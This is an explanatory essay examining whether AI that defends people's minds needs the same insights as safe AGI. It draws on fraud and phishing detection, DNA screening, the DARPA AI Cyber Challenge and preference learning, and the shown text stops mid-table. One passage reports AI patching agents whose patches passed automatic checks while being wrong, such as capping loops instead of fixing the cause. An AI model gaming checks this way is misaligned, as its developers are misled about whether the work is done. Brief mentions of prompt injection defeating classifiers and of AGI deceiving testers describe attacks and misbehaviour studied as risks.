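# Does AI that protects people need the same mathematical and philosophical insights as safe AGI?

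## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

Defensive AI is artificial intelligence designed to protect people, or the systems they depend on, from harm by others, including other AI systems. Banks, for example, run models over card payments to catch fraud. Research on safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead concerns a machine with general abilities at or above the human level that does not cause a catastrophe through its own aims or errors. In the autumn of 2022, Pasha Kamyshev, who had worked for social media companies and search engines, argued that one kind of defensive AI, a system that shields people from attempts to change their behaviour, will likely need the same mathematical and philosophical insights as safe AGI.

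He made the claim in a single sentence, midway through six essays on LessWrong, a web forum where people have long discussed AI risk. The sentence has several possible meanings, and whether it is true depends largely on which one a reader chooses.

### Narrow, general, aligned

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) defines narrow AI as AI that specialises in one task, or in a few very similar ones, such as a chess program. General-purpose AI, such as a chatbot, can do a wide range of tasks. AGI is a possible future system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) instead defines AGI as AI that does most cognitive work as well as humans, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The choice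 among these definitions doesn't affect Kamyshev's claim, because each describes something far broader than a filter.

The glossary of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. The difficulty is deciding whose intentions count. A feed that keeps its users scrolling until two in the morning may do exactly what the company intended, but an AI meant to protect those users has to answer to them.

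The meaning of "narrow" has become less clear since 2022. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts as general-purpose any system that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks, and it excludes self-driving cars as narrow. By that test, a defender that runs on a large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots) is not narrow. Such defenders exist, at least as prototypes. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested an off-the-shelf model as a lookout for manipulation in a study with 120 people. Kamyshev's claim still makes sense for these systems if "narrow" describes the job and not the model. A narrow system is then one that is built and allowed to do one kind of task, whatever model it runs on.

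### From news feeds to a defender

In his series *AI as a Civilizational Risk*, published between 29 October and 3 November 2022, Kamyshev worries mainly about the ranked news feed. A social media company picks a number it wants to raise, usually time on the site. It shows different versions of the feed to different groups of users (A/B testing), keeps whichever version raises the number, and repeats. This doesn't require a neural network, but Kamyshev still counts the result as narrow AI because, he says, it has an "optimization nature". The topics that hold attention are often wedge issues, which split a population into hostile camps, so the feed fills up with them and people come to trust one another less. Search engines are his counterexample, because they count it as a success when a user clicks quickly and does not come back.

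His main concern is trust. He models a group's social cohesion as the extent to which each member acts as though the whole group's welfare were a goal, and he believes that empires fall when cohesion runs out. He put the risk of Western civilisation collapsing (through hyperinflation, civil war or a life expectancy below 65) at 31 per cent by 2033 if narrow AI stays unaligned, and at 92 per cent by 2070 if neither narrow nor general AI becomes aligned.

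Those figures are one man's guesses, based on analogies with earlier empires and on correlations between social media use and poor mental health. The general story has better support. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) develops an "accumulative" path to catastrophe, in which local disruptions by AI wear down institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock sets off a cascade of failures. The claim about defence does not depend on the forecast, since someone who dismisses the prediction that the West will fall by 2033 can still want something to protect teenagers from social media feeds.

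Kamyshev called this a "defensive AI". Drawing on OpenAI's early idea that everybody should have an AI for defence, he asked whether individuals could run their own narrow AIs against the ones that modify behaviour. His defender would browse the web alongside a user or her children and flag content that was hostile, inappropriate or too far "out of distribution", meaning too unlike what is normal. It might label a page as destructive to her mind, reorder information to lower her stress, or tell her to turn everything off. We can call this a personal defender, meaning a defensive AI that screens what one person reads, sees and hears, on that person's behalf.

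The idea is still current. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a rough research note, describes "guardian angels" that run on top of a person's mail, chat and phone and warn her when she is about to do something she could seriously regret. They monitor the user's own actions, whereas Kamyshev's defender monitors what other people and their machines are doing to her.

He thought such a defender was possible in theory but very hard to build in practice, harder than attack. He then claimed that defensive narrow AIs "will likely need the same mathematical and philosophical insights for safe AGI". His one example was that to train a defender by existing methods, somebody would first have to label changes to a person as good or bad. He also wrote that if people still have no such defenders, that is evidence that humanity is not on the path to safe AGI.

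His remarks on spam filters give the best list of the insights he had in mind. Spammers will not make their algorithms safe just because society asks them to, so the filters must improve. For that he wanted philosophical research into which utility functions (rules that score outcomes by how good they are) are safe to optimise, and work in game theory and decision theory so that a filter keeps functioning while people try to subvert it. In *AI as a Civilizational Risk Part 6/6* he described the ability to define, measure and act on the difference between proper and improper modification of behaviour as a direction central to both civilisational and existential risk. He also asked there for a mathematics of what makes one system "more aligned" than another.

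He thought a fully general solution requires a formal specification of what a human being is or ought to be. One of his examples is gut bacteria, which influence what people crave. Whether the bacteria count as part of the person or as an outside influence depends on whether one takes the view of physics, medicine or moral responsibility. He thought this puzzle was easier than telling a parasitic idea from a beneficial one.

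His claim about shared insights applies to the personal defender, not to software that protects social cohesion. He argued that mental health is partly a group matter, so social cohesion needs a defence separate from anything an individual runs, and that the software for this might not have to be an AI. He expected something closer to PageRank, the algorithm that ranks web pages by the links between them, and was developing a version for his own start-up. Even this software would have to distinguish healthy group dynamics from unhealthy ones.

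### How the series gets from feeds to AGI

*AI as a Civilizational Risk Part 5/6* connects the two risks in two ways, and only one of them bears on the claim.

The first connection is about who builds the AGI. Kamyshev argues that a group with low cohesion will end up coordinating on goals that run against human welfare, so safe AGI has to come from a group with high cohesion. He adds that such a group can exist only if somebody fends off the narrow AIs that erode cohesion. If he is right, defence against those AIs is a precondition of safe AGI, but it doesn't follow that the two need the same insights. A working electricity supply is also a precondition, and power engineers don't need the same theory as alignment researchers.

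The other connection does concern theory. He writes that the smaller problems are often instances of "the big meta-problem", in which a system maximizes one measure and damages everything the measure leaves out. He also expects the dangerous AGI to develop from today's persuasion systems. He thinks it highly likely that the AI that gains a decisive advantage over its rivals will be one designed for propaganda, since it could rally people against competing projects.

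Much of the claim's plausibility depends on that expectation. If a dangerous AGI is a far more powerful version of a feed, then most of the safety problem is deciding what an AI may do to a person, and building a personal defender involves a smaller version of the same problem. A researcher who worries more about an AGI that deceives its developers during testing, or takes over their computers, will have more to find out.

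### Guarding machines and guarding minds

"Defensive AI" now often means something different from Kamyshev's browsing companion. In *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) uses the term for models that learn normal activity and flag departures from it, such as a fraudulent card payment, silent code execution at an electrical substation, or an order for synthetic DNA that contains toxin genes. He wants the United States to fund such systems as a third pillar of its AI strategy, alongside containment (chiefly export controls on chips) and alignment (the safeguards developers build into their models).

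If defence is a separate pillar, people can build it without waiting for alignment. Nouri and Kamyshev are mostly talking about different things, so their claims conflict less than they seem to. Nouri's best examples protect machines and supplies. An operator can record the voltages of a healthy grid, and everyone at the utility agrees that an intruder's code shouldn't run. A mind has no such baseline, because people change their beliefs and plans all the time in response to what others tell them, and they are often better off for it.

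*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also keeps the two apart. For biological attacks it lists measures such as screening DNA orders, and for cyberattacks multi-factor authentication and isolating infected networks. For synthetic media, influence and manipulation it lists media literacy, labels on AI-generated content, detectors, corrections and legal liability. Most of that last group deals with where content came from, whether a machine made it and whether anyone disclosed this, and hardly any of it deals with how the content affects the reader. Nouri's proposals on disinformation similarly focus on detecting synthetic artefacts and coordinated bots, and he concedes that current detection tools are not keeping up.

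Some threats involve both minds and machines. Phishing deceives a person to get into a machine, and a mail provider can catch much of it from patterns on the machine side. Still, the distinction between defending minds and defending machines settles the scope of the claim. The claim is clearly false of all defensive AI, since banks already catch fraud without any theory of what is good for people, so the version worth examining is about AI that defends minds.

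Unlike a grid monitor, a defender of minds hides things, reorders things and gives advice, so it is itself an AI that modifies its user's behaviour. Forethought uses the name "fallen angels" for close relatives of its guardian angels that constrain or manipulate people's choices. Whoever builds the defender has to know which of the two it is. That is a reason to take Kamyshev seriously, and it does not depend on his claims about the collapse of the West.

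### Four messages

Suppose that a woman, Ruth, has a personal defender on her phone, and that four messages arrive one evening.

- A charity asks for money for famine relief, above a photograph of a crying child.
- An advertiser offers her a diet plan. Its software has noticed that she lingers on pictures of thin women, and has picked the wording to suit.
- A colleague forwards a political essay. It argues, soundly, that a policy Ruth has supported for years does harm, and it will upset her.
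- An old friend writes to urge her to leave her job.

Most people would probably want the defender to stop the diet advertisement, or at least put a warning on it, and let the rest through. It is hard to find a rule that does this. If the defender flags emotional pressure, it catches the charity and probably the essay too. If it flags attempts to change what Ruth does, it catches the friend's letter, whose advice would change Ruth's life far more than a diet would. A check for false statements may miss the advertisement, which need not contain any. A check for machine-made text fails if a human copywriter writes the advertisement or the friend asks a chatbot to tidy up her letter.

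Kamyshev's own suggestions do no better. The diet advertisement may well be the most ordinary thing on Ruth's phone, so a detector of "out of distribution" content would let it through and block the essay. A defender that reorders her messages to lower her stress would also push the essay far down the list. And the right answer can depend on facts that aren't in the message. For example, the friend might collect a fee if Ruth joins her firm, or Ruth might have asked last week for help with losing weight.

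### What "the same insights" could mean

D is the set of insights that an adequate personal defender needs, and S is the set that safe AGI needs. These definitions are meaningful only if "need" and "insight" are defined fairly strictly.

Brewers made good beer for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. Microbiology was a great help to them when it came, and they plainly had not needed it. Likewise an insight belongs in D only if nobody can build an adequate defender without it. That it would make the defender better is not enough. ("Adequate" hides a further choice, because a defender that copes with today's advertisers might be useless against a much more capable manipulator. D may grow with the opponent.)

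An insight here is a piece of understanding that someone could state and apply to a different system. Examples would be a definition of manipulation that handled Ruth's four messages for the right reasons, or a theorem about when it is safe to optimise an imperfect measure. An engineering solution only has to work in the setting it was built for, like a blocklist that somebody updates every night or a classifier that passes its tests for reasons nobody can explain. If a defender of that sort protected Ruth well, it would be evidence against the claim, because its builders would have succeeded without the insight and would have nothing to pass on to people working on AGI.

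With that in place, the claim could mean any of the following.

- **D = S.** The theory for either project is the theory for both. Whoever finishes one has finished the other, apart from the engineering.
- **D is a proper part of S.** A defender needs some of what safe AGI needs and nothing else. Defenders can come first, and each insight behind them counts towards safe AGI.
- **S is a proper part of D.** A defender needs everything that safe AGI needs, and more besides, perhaps because it has an opponent who adapts. No adequate defender can then arrive before the theory of safe AGI is complete.
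- **Partial overlap.** Each project has needs of its own and they share some. The question becomes how large the shared part is, and whether it contains the hard problems.

The claim would be false if the sets had nothing in common, or if D were empty because engineering is enough.

Kamyshev does not choose among these, and different parts of his text support different readings. Taken literally, the sentence means that defenders need the insights that safe AGI needs, which puts all of S inside D. His example about labelled data supports only the claim that one item belongs to both. Elsewhere he leans towards treating D as the smaller set. He suggests that some of the research behind spam filters may be a "more accessible" version of alignment research, and in *AI as a Civilizational Risk Part 5/6* he writes that algorithms which at least do not reduce social cohesion are necessary, "though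 more is needed for a fully aligned AGI". That last remark is about cohesion, not Ruth's phone, so it is indirect evidence. Still, partial overlap, or D inside S, seems the most charitable reading, and the literal one looks like loose phrasing.

His moral about missing defenders holds only if D lies inside S, or nearly so, because otherwise a gap in D need not be a gap in S. It also assumes that missing insights are the reason nobody has built the defenders, when the reason could be commercial. Forethought points out that platforms funded by advertising might actively resist add-ons that filter their feeds, because the add-ons would cost them money. Personal defenders could therefore be missing for lack of a business model even if the philosophy had been solved.

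### Why the answer matters

If Kamyshev is right, we can't get around alignment by building defensive AI first, but work on defence is also work on alignment. The first consequence requires the hard problems of S to lie inside D. The second requires only some overlap between D and S, provided that people who build defenders actually work on the overlapping part. The second could therefore hold without the first. For example, defenders might draw on a few of the easier insights and arrive early, with most of alignment still to do.

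Funders are already supporting various kinds of defence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation to causes that include technical solutions to AI resilience (the capacity of societies to withstand and recover from AI-related harm), and seed grants from the UK AI Security Institute, totalling up to £4 million, for projects that safeguard societal systems. A funder who backs personal defenders in the hope of protecting people before anyone solves alignment is betting that the hard problems lie outside D. If they lie inside it, the defenders will come too late to do that, though the research on them will at least have addressed problems that also need solving for safe AGI.

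## When can a system protect people without a theory of their values?

The people who build a bank's fraud filter need to know which payments the customers authorised, and the customers can tell them without anyone deciding how those customers ought to live. For some other defences too, somebody can state what the system should catch without saying what a good life is. These cases are the strongest counterexamples to Kamyshev's claim. They also make his worry clearer, because the steps that are easy in these cases become hard when the system has to protect a mind.

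### From a message to a flag

Suppose Ruth's mail provider wants to catch phishing. Its engineers start with features, which are measurable facts about a message, such as the age of the sender's web domain or whether a link leads where it appears to lead. (If the detector runs on a language model, the features are long lists of numbers that the model computes from the text, so nobody picks them by hand.) The engineers also need labels, so someone marks each message in a large set of old mail as an attack or not. Training adjusts the detector until its outputs fit those labels. The detector then gives each new message an estimated probability p of being an attack. The estimates are calibrated if about a fifth of the messages with a p of 0.2 are attacks, and likewise for other values of p.

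The engineers still have to choose a threshold, the value of p above which the detector flags a message. That depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Call the cost of a false alarm F and the cost of a miss M, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging a message is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so it costs (1 − p)F on average. Letting the message through costs pM on average. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

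pM > (1 − p)F.

Adding pF to both sides and dividing by F + M gives the rule:

flag when p > F / (F + M).

If a stolen password would cost Ruth $500 and retrieving a genuine message from her junk folder would be $5 worth of trouble, the threshold is 5/505, or about 1 per cent, so the provider should flag many messages that are probably harmless. If flagging meant deleting the message, F would be larger and the threshold would rise.

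Detectors of this kind arguably avoid the alignment problem altogether. In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) distinguish "strategic" learners, which change the world while maximising a reward, from learners that only fit data. They prove that learning from a body of examples is not strategic. They argue that the danger comes when a company releases a system and lets it keep learning from the effects of its own actions, which is roughly how Kamyshev's news feed improves.

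The proof assumes that the examples come independently from one fixed source. Phishing violates this assumption because phishers rewrite their messages once a filter blocks them. The filter becomes less accurate as a result, but it doesn't start manipulating Ruth. The more serious limit is that a non-strategic system can still cause harm. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues class Netflix's recommendations as non-strategic, yet those recommendations led to binge viewing.

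### Why most alarms can be false

Because attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 messages are attacks, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless messages. It flags 99 attacks and 999 harmless messages, so only about 9 per cent of its 1,098 flags are correct.

The figure is low because the base rate, the share of attacks among all messages, is low. If 10,000 of the 100,000 messages were attacks, the same detector would raise 9,900 true alarms and about 900 false ones, and 92 per cent of its flags would be right.

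A detector whose flags are wrong ten times out of eleven can still be useful. If the provider knows only that the detector flagged a message, p is 9 per cent, and by the rule above, acting on the flag is worthwhile when a miss is more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm. This condition is easy to meet when acting on a flag only means moving a message to another folder, but much harder when an expert has to spend an afternoon on each flag.

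People who maintain widely used software are in that second position. OpenSSL, whose encryption code much of the internet relies on, received a little over 400 reports of possible security flaws in twelve months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Only 43 led to an entry in the public catalogue of flaws. This share is close to the 9 per cent in the example only by coincidence, and some of the other reports may have been accurate but unimportant. An engineer still had to deal with all of them, and showing that nobody can exploit a weakness is often harder than showing that somebody can.

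### The value judgements that remain

People's values enter this procedure through the labels and the weights given to the two kinds of error. Someone has to decide whether a pushy but lawful sales email counts as an attack, and how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. The two errors may also harm different people. Ruth suffers if the filter hides a message from her sister, while her bank may have to refund her if a phishing message gets through, so they might want different thresholds.

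But these are small judgements, and people mostly agree on them. A monk and a stockbroker would label a password-stealing message the same way. They also don't need to agree exactly on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If one says 50 times and the other says 200, their thresholds are about 2 per cent and 0.5 per cent. A good detector will give few messages a p between those two values, so they can share a filter despite disagreeing.

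### What a proof leaves open

For some kinds of protection, engineers can do better than good average performance. In formal verification, they write a specification, a statement in a logical language of what a program must do, and prove that the program meets it. Software can check each step of the proof. The proof covers every input the specification allows, including those no attacker has thought of yet, while testing covers only the inputs tried.

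The protection then depends on the specification. Suppose a programmer wants to sort a list of numbers and specifies that each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, which is easy to overlook. Similarly, engineers might prove that Ruth's mail filter never deletes or sends a message. They can't prove that it stops every message that is bad for her, because nobody knows how to write "bad for her" in logic.

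Proofs also get difficult quickly as programs become more complex. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects the main results. No general procedure can verify every interesting property of every program, and even simple properties of a common kind of neural network are NP-complete to verify (roughly, the time that known methods need can grow very quickly with the size of the network). Großmann points out that these are worst cases, so proofs about restricted systems are still possible. In practice, it is easier to prove things about the simple code around a detector, such as a list of actions it may take, than about the detector's judgement. Großmann doubts that anyone can guarantee alignment in open-ended use, but he accepts that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. Most of the defences in this section are of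 that kind.

### Finding and repairing software flaws

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge. Teams built systems that find security flaws in software and repair them without human help. In the final, in August 2025, seven systems ran for about 143 hours on versions of real open-source programs. The programs contained 63 flaws that the organisers knew about, and the organisers had planted most of them.

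A system could prove that a flaw existed by producing an input that made the program misbehave, for example by crashing. It could also submit a patch that removed the flaw and kept the program working. A computer could largely check whether these succeeded, and the remaining value judgements were in the scoring. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a patch earned up to six points and a proof up to two, and a team with half its submissions wrong on a challenge lost about 6 per cent of its score for that challenge. This penalty for false alarms affected the ranking, since the team Theori came third but would have come second without it.

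DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent). At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37 and 25 per cent. Patches took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counts 18, with 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patched. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending on computing and language models at $359,000, or about $152 per successful task. This is not the cost per patch, because a task could also be a proof or a correct verdict on someone else's bug report.

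The contest was easier than these percentages suggest. When Zhang and colleagues ran a standard fuzzer (a program that feeds another program many varied inputs until something breaks) under ideal conditions, it found 34 of the 63 flaws by itself. But the competing systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed, which Zhang and colleagues attribute largely to the language models inside those systems.

The errors in the patches are more relevant to Kamyshev's claim. Zhang and colleagues also ran two simpler AI agents, one of them a component of the winning system, on the same flaws outside the contest. Two reviewers then inspected every patch that passed all the automatic checks, and found that 37.7 per cent of one agent's and 45.6 per cent of the other's were wrong. One patch stopped a crash in an image library but produced wrong colours along the edges. When a program got stuck in an endless loop,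 a common error was to cap the number of repetitions without fixing the cause.

This is a mild case of what Kamyshev calls "the big meta-problem". The checks were a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers wanted, and some patches satisfied the proxy at the expense of things it left out. So even defending machines involves some of the difficulties that alignment researchers face, but here a competent reviewer can look at a patch and see that it is wrong. Better tests and careful reviewers reduce the damage without a theory of which proxies are safe to optimise.

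### The shortage of reviewers

In 2025 Nouri expected that specialised systems would defend power grids and DNA suppliers, and that off-the-shelf chatbots would not. For software flaws, the largest effort of 2026 has relied on a general model. In April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its strongest models so that they can find flaws before attackers do. By late May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported, the company and about 50 partners had used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. It still counts as a narrow system, because the job is narrow. (A general model does bring a risk that a spam filter doesn't, since it may take actions that nobody authorised.)

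Repairs have not kept pace with the discovery of flaws. In May, Ticong's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (2026) reported 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source projects, and The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* reported that 97 had been patched. By early November there were 37,966 candidates, according to an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Reviewers had confirmed 5,276 of them as real and distinct, and developers had publicly fixed 217, about 4 per cent of the confirmed flaws and 0.6 per cent of the candidates.

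Garrity thinks Anthropic oversold the project. The low number of fixes is weak evidence for that, because the software's maintainers had already received reports of most of the confirmed flaws, and repairs take time. The false alarms are stronger evidence. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. He had reviewed 34 by 6 November, and 19 of those were not vulnerabilities.

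False alarms like these have already changed how projects deal with outsiders. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that the curl developers stopped paying for bug reports because poor and invented ones, some written by AI, had become unmanageable. Google suspended its reward programme for open-source flaws on 1 October 2026 for a similar reason. One response is to filter AI findings before reporting them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

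The main limit on this kind of defence, then, is a lack of skilled people to check and repair things. The shortage is serious, but no insight into human values would solve it.

### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests for sequences that could help someone produce a toxin or a pathogen. Recently, they have had to account for attackers who might use AI.

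*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested whether screening tools could still recognise dangerous proteins after AI design software had altered them. The tools could not do so reliably and missed thousands of altered versions. The researchers then developed and deployed patches. An earlier preprint by the same team, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reported that the patched tools detected an average of 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work like the original protein, based on computer predictions rather than laboratory tests. Because nearly all orders are presumably harmless, a high detection rate doesn't by itself show how many flagged orders are dangerous.

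Still, the researchers used biology and software to close most of a gap that AI had opened. To label a sequence, they had to judge whether the protein would do what a known toxin does, but they didn't need to consider what is good for the customer.

Screening also lets us test whether the remaining value judgements are small. In *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, the US standards agency NIST sent the same unlabelled sequences to the developers of several screening tools. Every tool caught more than 95 per cent of the sequences of concern and classified more than 97 per cent of all sequences correctly. Most disagreements involved a single tool and came from differences in method or in what its developers counted as a "sequence of concern".

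That definition can make a large practical difference. US guidance now recommends flagging dangerous sequences even when they don't come from an organism on the official control list. *A Sensitivity Study for Interpreting Nucleic Acid Sequence Screening* ran one screening program on one data set and found that this wider definition produced 4.5 times as many flags, which somebody has to pay to check. A company and a regulator can therefore disagree sharply about how much to spend on prevention, but they both want to prevent the same outcome, and they can settle the disagreement by bargaining or by regulation.

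### Which versions of the claim survive

These cases show that defensive AI does not always need the same insights as safe AGI, since the defences already work to a useful degree and nobody has those insights yet. The argument about labelled data in *AI as a Civilizational Risk Part 3/6* holds only when the defender has to judge mental states. Labels can also record that a program crashed or that a customer never authorised a payment.

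Protecting individuals is sometimes easy too. A system that kept phishing away from Ruth would do her a lot of good, and its builders wouldn't need a theory of her welfare. Protection is easy, for machines or people, when somebody can say what counts as an attack without first saying what is good for the victim, and when a person who reviews a case afterwards can tell if the system got it wrong. Some attacks on machines fail this test. Großmann cites work on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the material that an AI agent reads. When the attack works by manipulating the context, existing classifiers do little better than chance, and a fixed rule either admits such attacks or blocks legitimate requests.

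The same kind of detector could be built for messages like the diet advertisement that reached Ruth's phone. The features are no harder to collect than before, and the software will still output a p. But p is the probability that a message belongs to the class that people labelled as bad, and people don't agree on which of these messages belong in that class. The right label may also depend on the reader.

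The harm from a mistake is also no longer small, and people no longer agree on how bad it is. If the defender wrongly hides the political essay, Ruth goes on supporting a harmful policy because she never met a sound argument against it. How bad that is depends on how much her thinking for herself matters compared with her peace of mind. The monk and the stockbroker may disagree about this enough to change what the defender does with many of her messages.

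Checking the results afterwards may not help. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a chatbot that learns to make people happy by making them less intelligent, and they doubt that a human observer would notice. In reply to a reader of his essay, Kamyshev calls defining harm to a person "in many ways the core problem". He would like people to help define what harms them, but he worries that a hostile AI may already have changed what they understand by harm. Such changes may be harder to notice than a patch that visibly spoils the colours in an image, because if a message has changed what Ruth wants, she may sincerely report that nothing is wrong.

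## How would a defender learn what is good for the person it protects?

Kamyshev's main argument for his claim is about training data. He gives it in a few sentences, and with the unstated steps filled in it goes like this:

- With existing methods, people train a defender on labelled examples.
- For a defender of minds, the labels must record which mental states are better than others, or which changes to a person are good and which are bad.
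- Nobody has an agreed way to assign those labels.
- Safe AGI also requires a way to tell good changes to people from bad ones.

If all of this is true, the people building personal defenders and the people working on safe AGI lack the same thing.

Agreeing on labels involves two problems. Kamyshev calls the question political, meaning that people would fight over the answer, and adds that it would be complicated even if it weren't political. A defender that serves one person can avoid the fight by using only her labels, but that doesn't help if she doesn't know the answer either. Kamyshev gives the least support for the premise about AGI. That premise depends on his expectation that dangerous AGI will grow out of persuasion systems, and someone who thinks an AGI could be safe simply because it accepts correction would reject the premise.

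In his fourth essay, Kamyshev argues that having an AI work out the labels is circular. The AI would need a goal, and someone would have to state it by specifying which kinds of human being we don't want to become, which is most of the original problem. He thinks simulations won't help much either. Testers can see that an AI has failed if it builds nanobots in a video game when it shouldn't, but they would struggle to say which changes to a simulated person were bad.

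The circle is a problem for a system that pursues whatever goal its builders write down, but less of one for a system that answers questions. A patient can ask her doctor whether a diet is safe without first defining health. She still needs some reason to trust the answer, so the difficulty moves from stating the goal to checking the advice, which helps only if checking the advice is easier.

### Where the labels could come from

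Clicks are the easiest evidence to collect, and news feeds already learn from them. Ruth lingers on pictures of thin women, so a defender that learned from her clicks would conclude that she wants the diet advertisement. It would keep her friend's letter, which she reads three times, and drop the political essay, which she closes after a paragraph. It would keep or drop the charity's message depending on whether guilt makes her open such messages or avoid them.

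In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured how far clicks can differ from what people say they want. For each of 806 American Twitter users, they collected the ten tweets that the platform's algorithm would have shown first and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about every tweet. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting behaviour, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. The tweets it picked expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Users did not prefer the political tweets it picked to those in the chronological feed.

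That suggests asking Ruth what she wants. She would probably turn down the diet advertisement, but she might well turn down the essay too. When Milli and colleagues built an alternative feed from tweets users said they valued, it contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have given people more of what they already agreed with. Ruth's answer about the charity could depend on the wording of the question, since she may want to hear about famines but not want anyone to make her feel guilty at bedtime. She wouldn't have mentioned a letter urging her to leave her job, because she wasn't expecting one.

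Checking whether Ruth later regrets her choice solves part of this problem. A month on, she may be sorry that she bought the diet plan and glad that she read the essay. But if the essay had been dishonest and had convinced her anyway, she would be just as glad. Her verdict on the friend's letter may depend mostly on luck, because good advice can lead to a firm that goes bankrupt. Kamyshev notes that a person might accept each of a series of small changes to herself but reject the end result if she could see it in advance. Somebody then has to decide whether to use the earlier or the later Ruth's judgment, and the decision matters more if the defender helped to change her.

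Experts could label some messages well. A doctor who knew Ruth's history could say whether the diet was dangerous for her, and an economist could check the essay's reasoning. The friend's letter is harder to label, because a new job might improve Ruth's sense of purpose but take up most of her evenings with her family. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers who study flourishing count health, life satisfaction, purpose, character and close relationships among its parts, and that what makes up a good life may vary with culture and circumstances. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in holding that some values have no common measure. If that is true of purpose and time with family, there are no correct weights for an expert to supply.

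The remaining candidate is a written constitution, a list of principles in ordinary language that a model applies case by case. Suppose Ruth's defender has two principles, to shield her from appeals to her insecurities and never to hide a sound argument from her. These give sensible results for the diet advertisement and the essay. They don't settle what to do about the charity, whose photograph works on her feelings even though the need behind it is real. Another principle about honest appeals might help, but it would then conflict with something else. Spizzirri says the instruction to be helpful and harmless has the same problem, because it states a conflict without resolving it. A constitution could probably handle all four messages if its author wrote it with them in mind, but then the author would already have labelled them.

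### Inferring wants from choices

Perhaps the builders could keep the easily collected data about Ruth's behaviour and correct it for her mistakes. Economists and computer scientists have both developed methods for working backwards from choices to preferences. Computer scientists call theirs inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds the behaviour that produces the most reward. These methods can work well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps project that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

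A common assumption is that people choose noisily. If an option a has utility U(a) for Ruth, the probability that she picks it is proportional to exp(βU(a)). Dividing by the total over all the options, b, makes the probabilities add up to 1:

P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(b)).

The number β measures how reliably she picks what is better for her. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she picks the best option almost every time. When she can only open a message or ignore it, dividing one probability by the other gives

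P(open) / P(ignore) = exp(β[U(open) − U(ignore)]).

Suppose Ruth opens three out of four diet advertisements. The ratio of opening to ignoring is then 3, so β[U(open) − U(ignore)] is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. If the builders assume β is 1, they will conclude opening such an advertisement is worth 1.1 units more to her than ignoring it.

Rawat and Rust show that economists reach the same formula by assuming that Ruth always takes the option that is best for her, and that her choices look random only because an observer can't see everything that matters to her. The formula follows if the hidden part has a particular bell-like distribution. It therefore fits Ruth's choices whether she often makes mistakes or never does, and the builders can't find out which is true by fitting it more closely.

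### Opposite wants, same behaviour

Ruth's click data can mislead the builders more badly than this. They have only the figure of 1.1, which is consistent with several accounts of Ruth. We add a term called the "push" to β[U(open) − U(ignore)] to represent any pull that the pictures exert on her regardless of what she wants.

| Account of Ruth | β | U(open) − U(ignore) | Push | Total | P(open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
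| She wants the advertisements and mostly acts on it | 1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| She dislikes them and tends to choose what she dislikes | −1 | −1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| She dislikes them, but the pictures draw her in | 1 | −1.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.75 |

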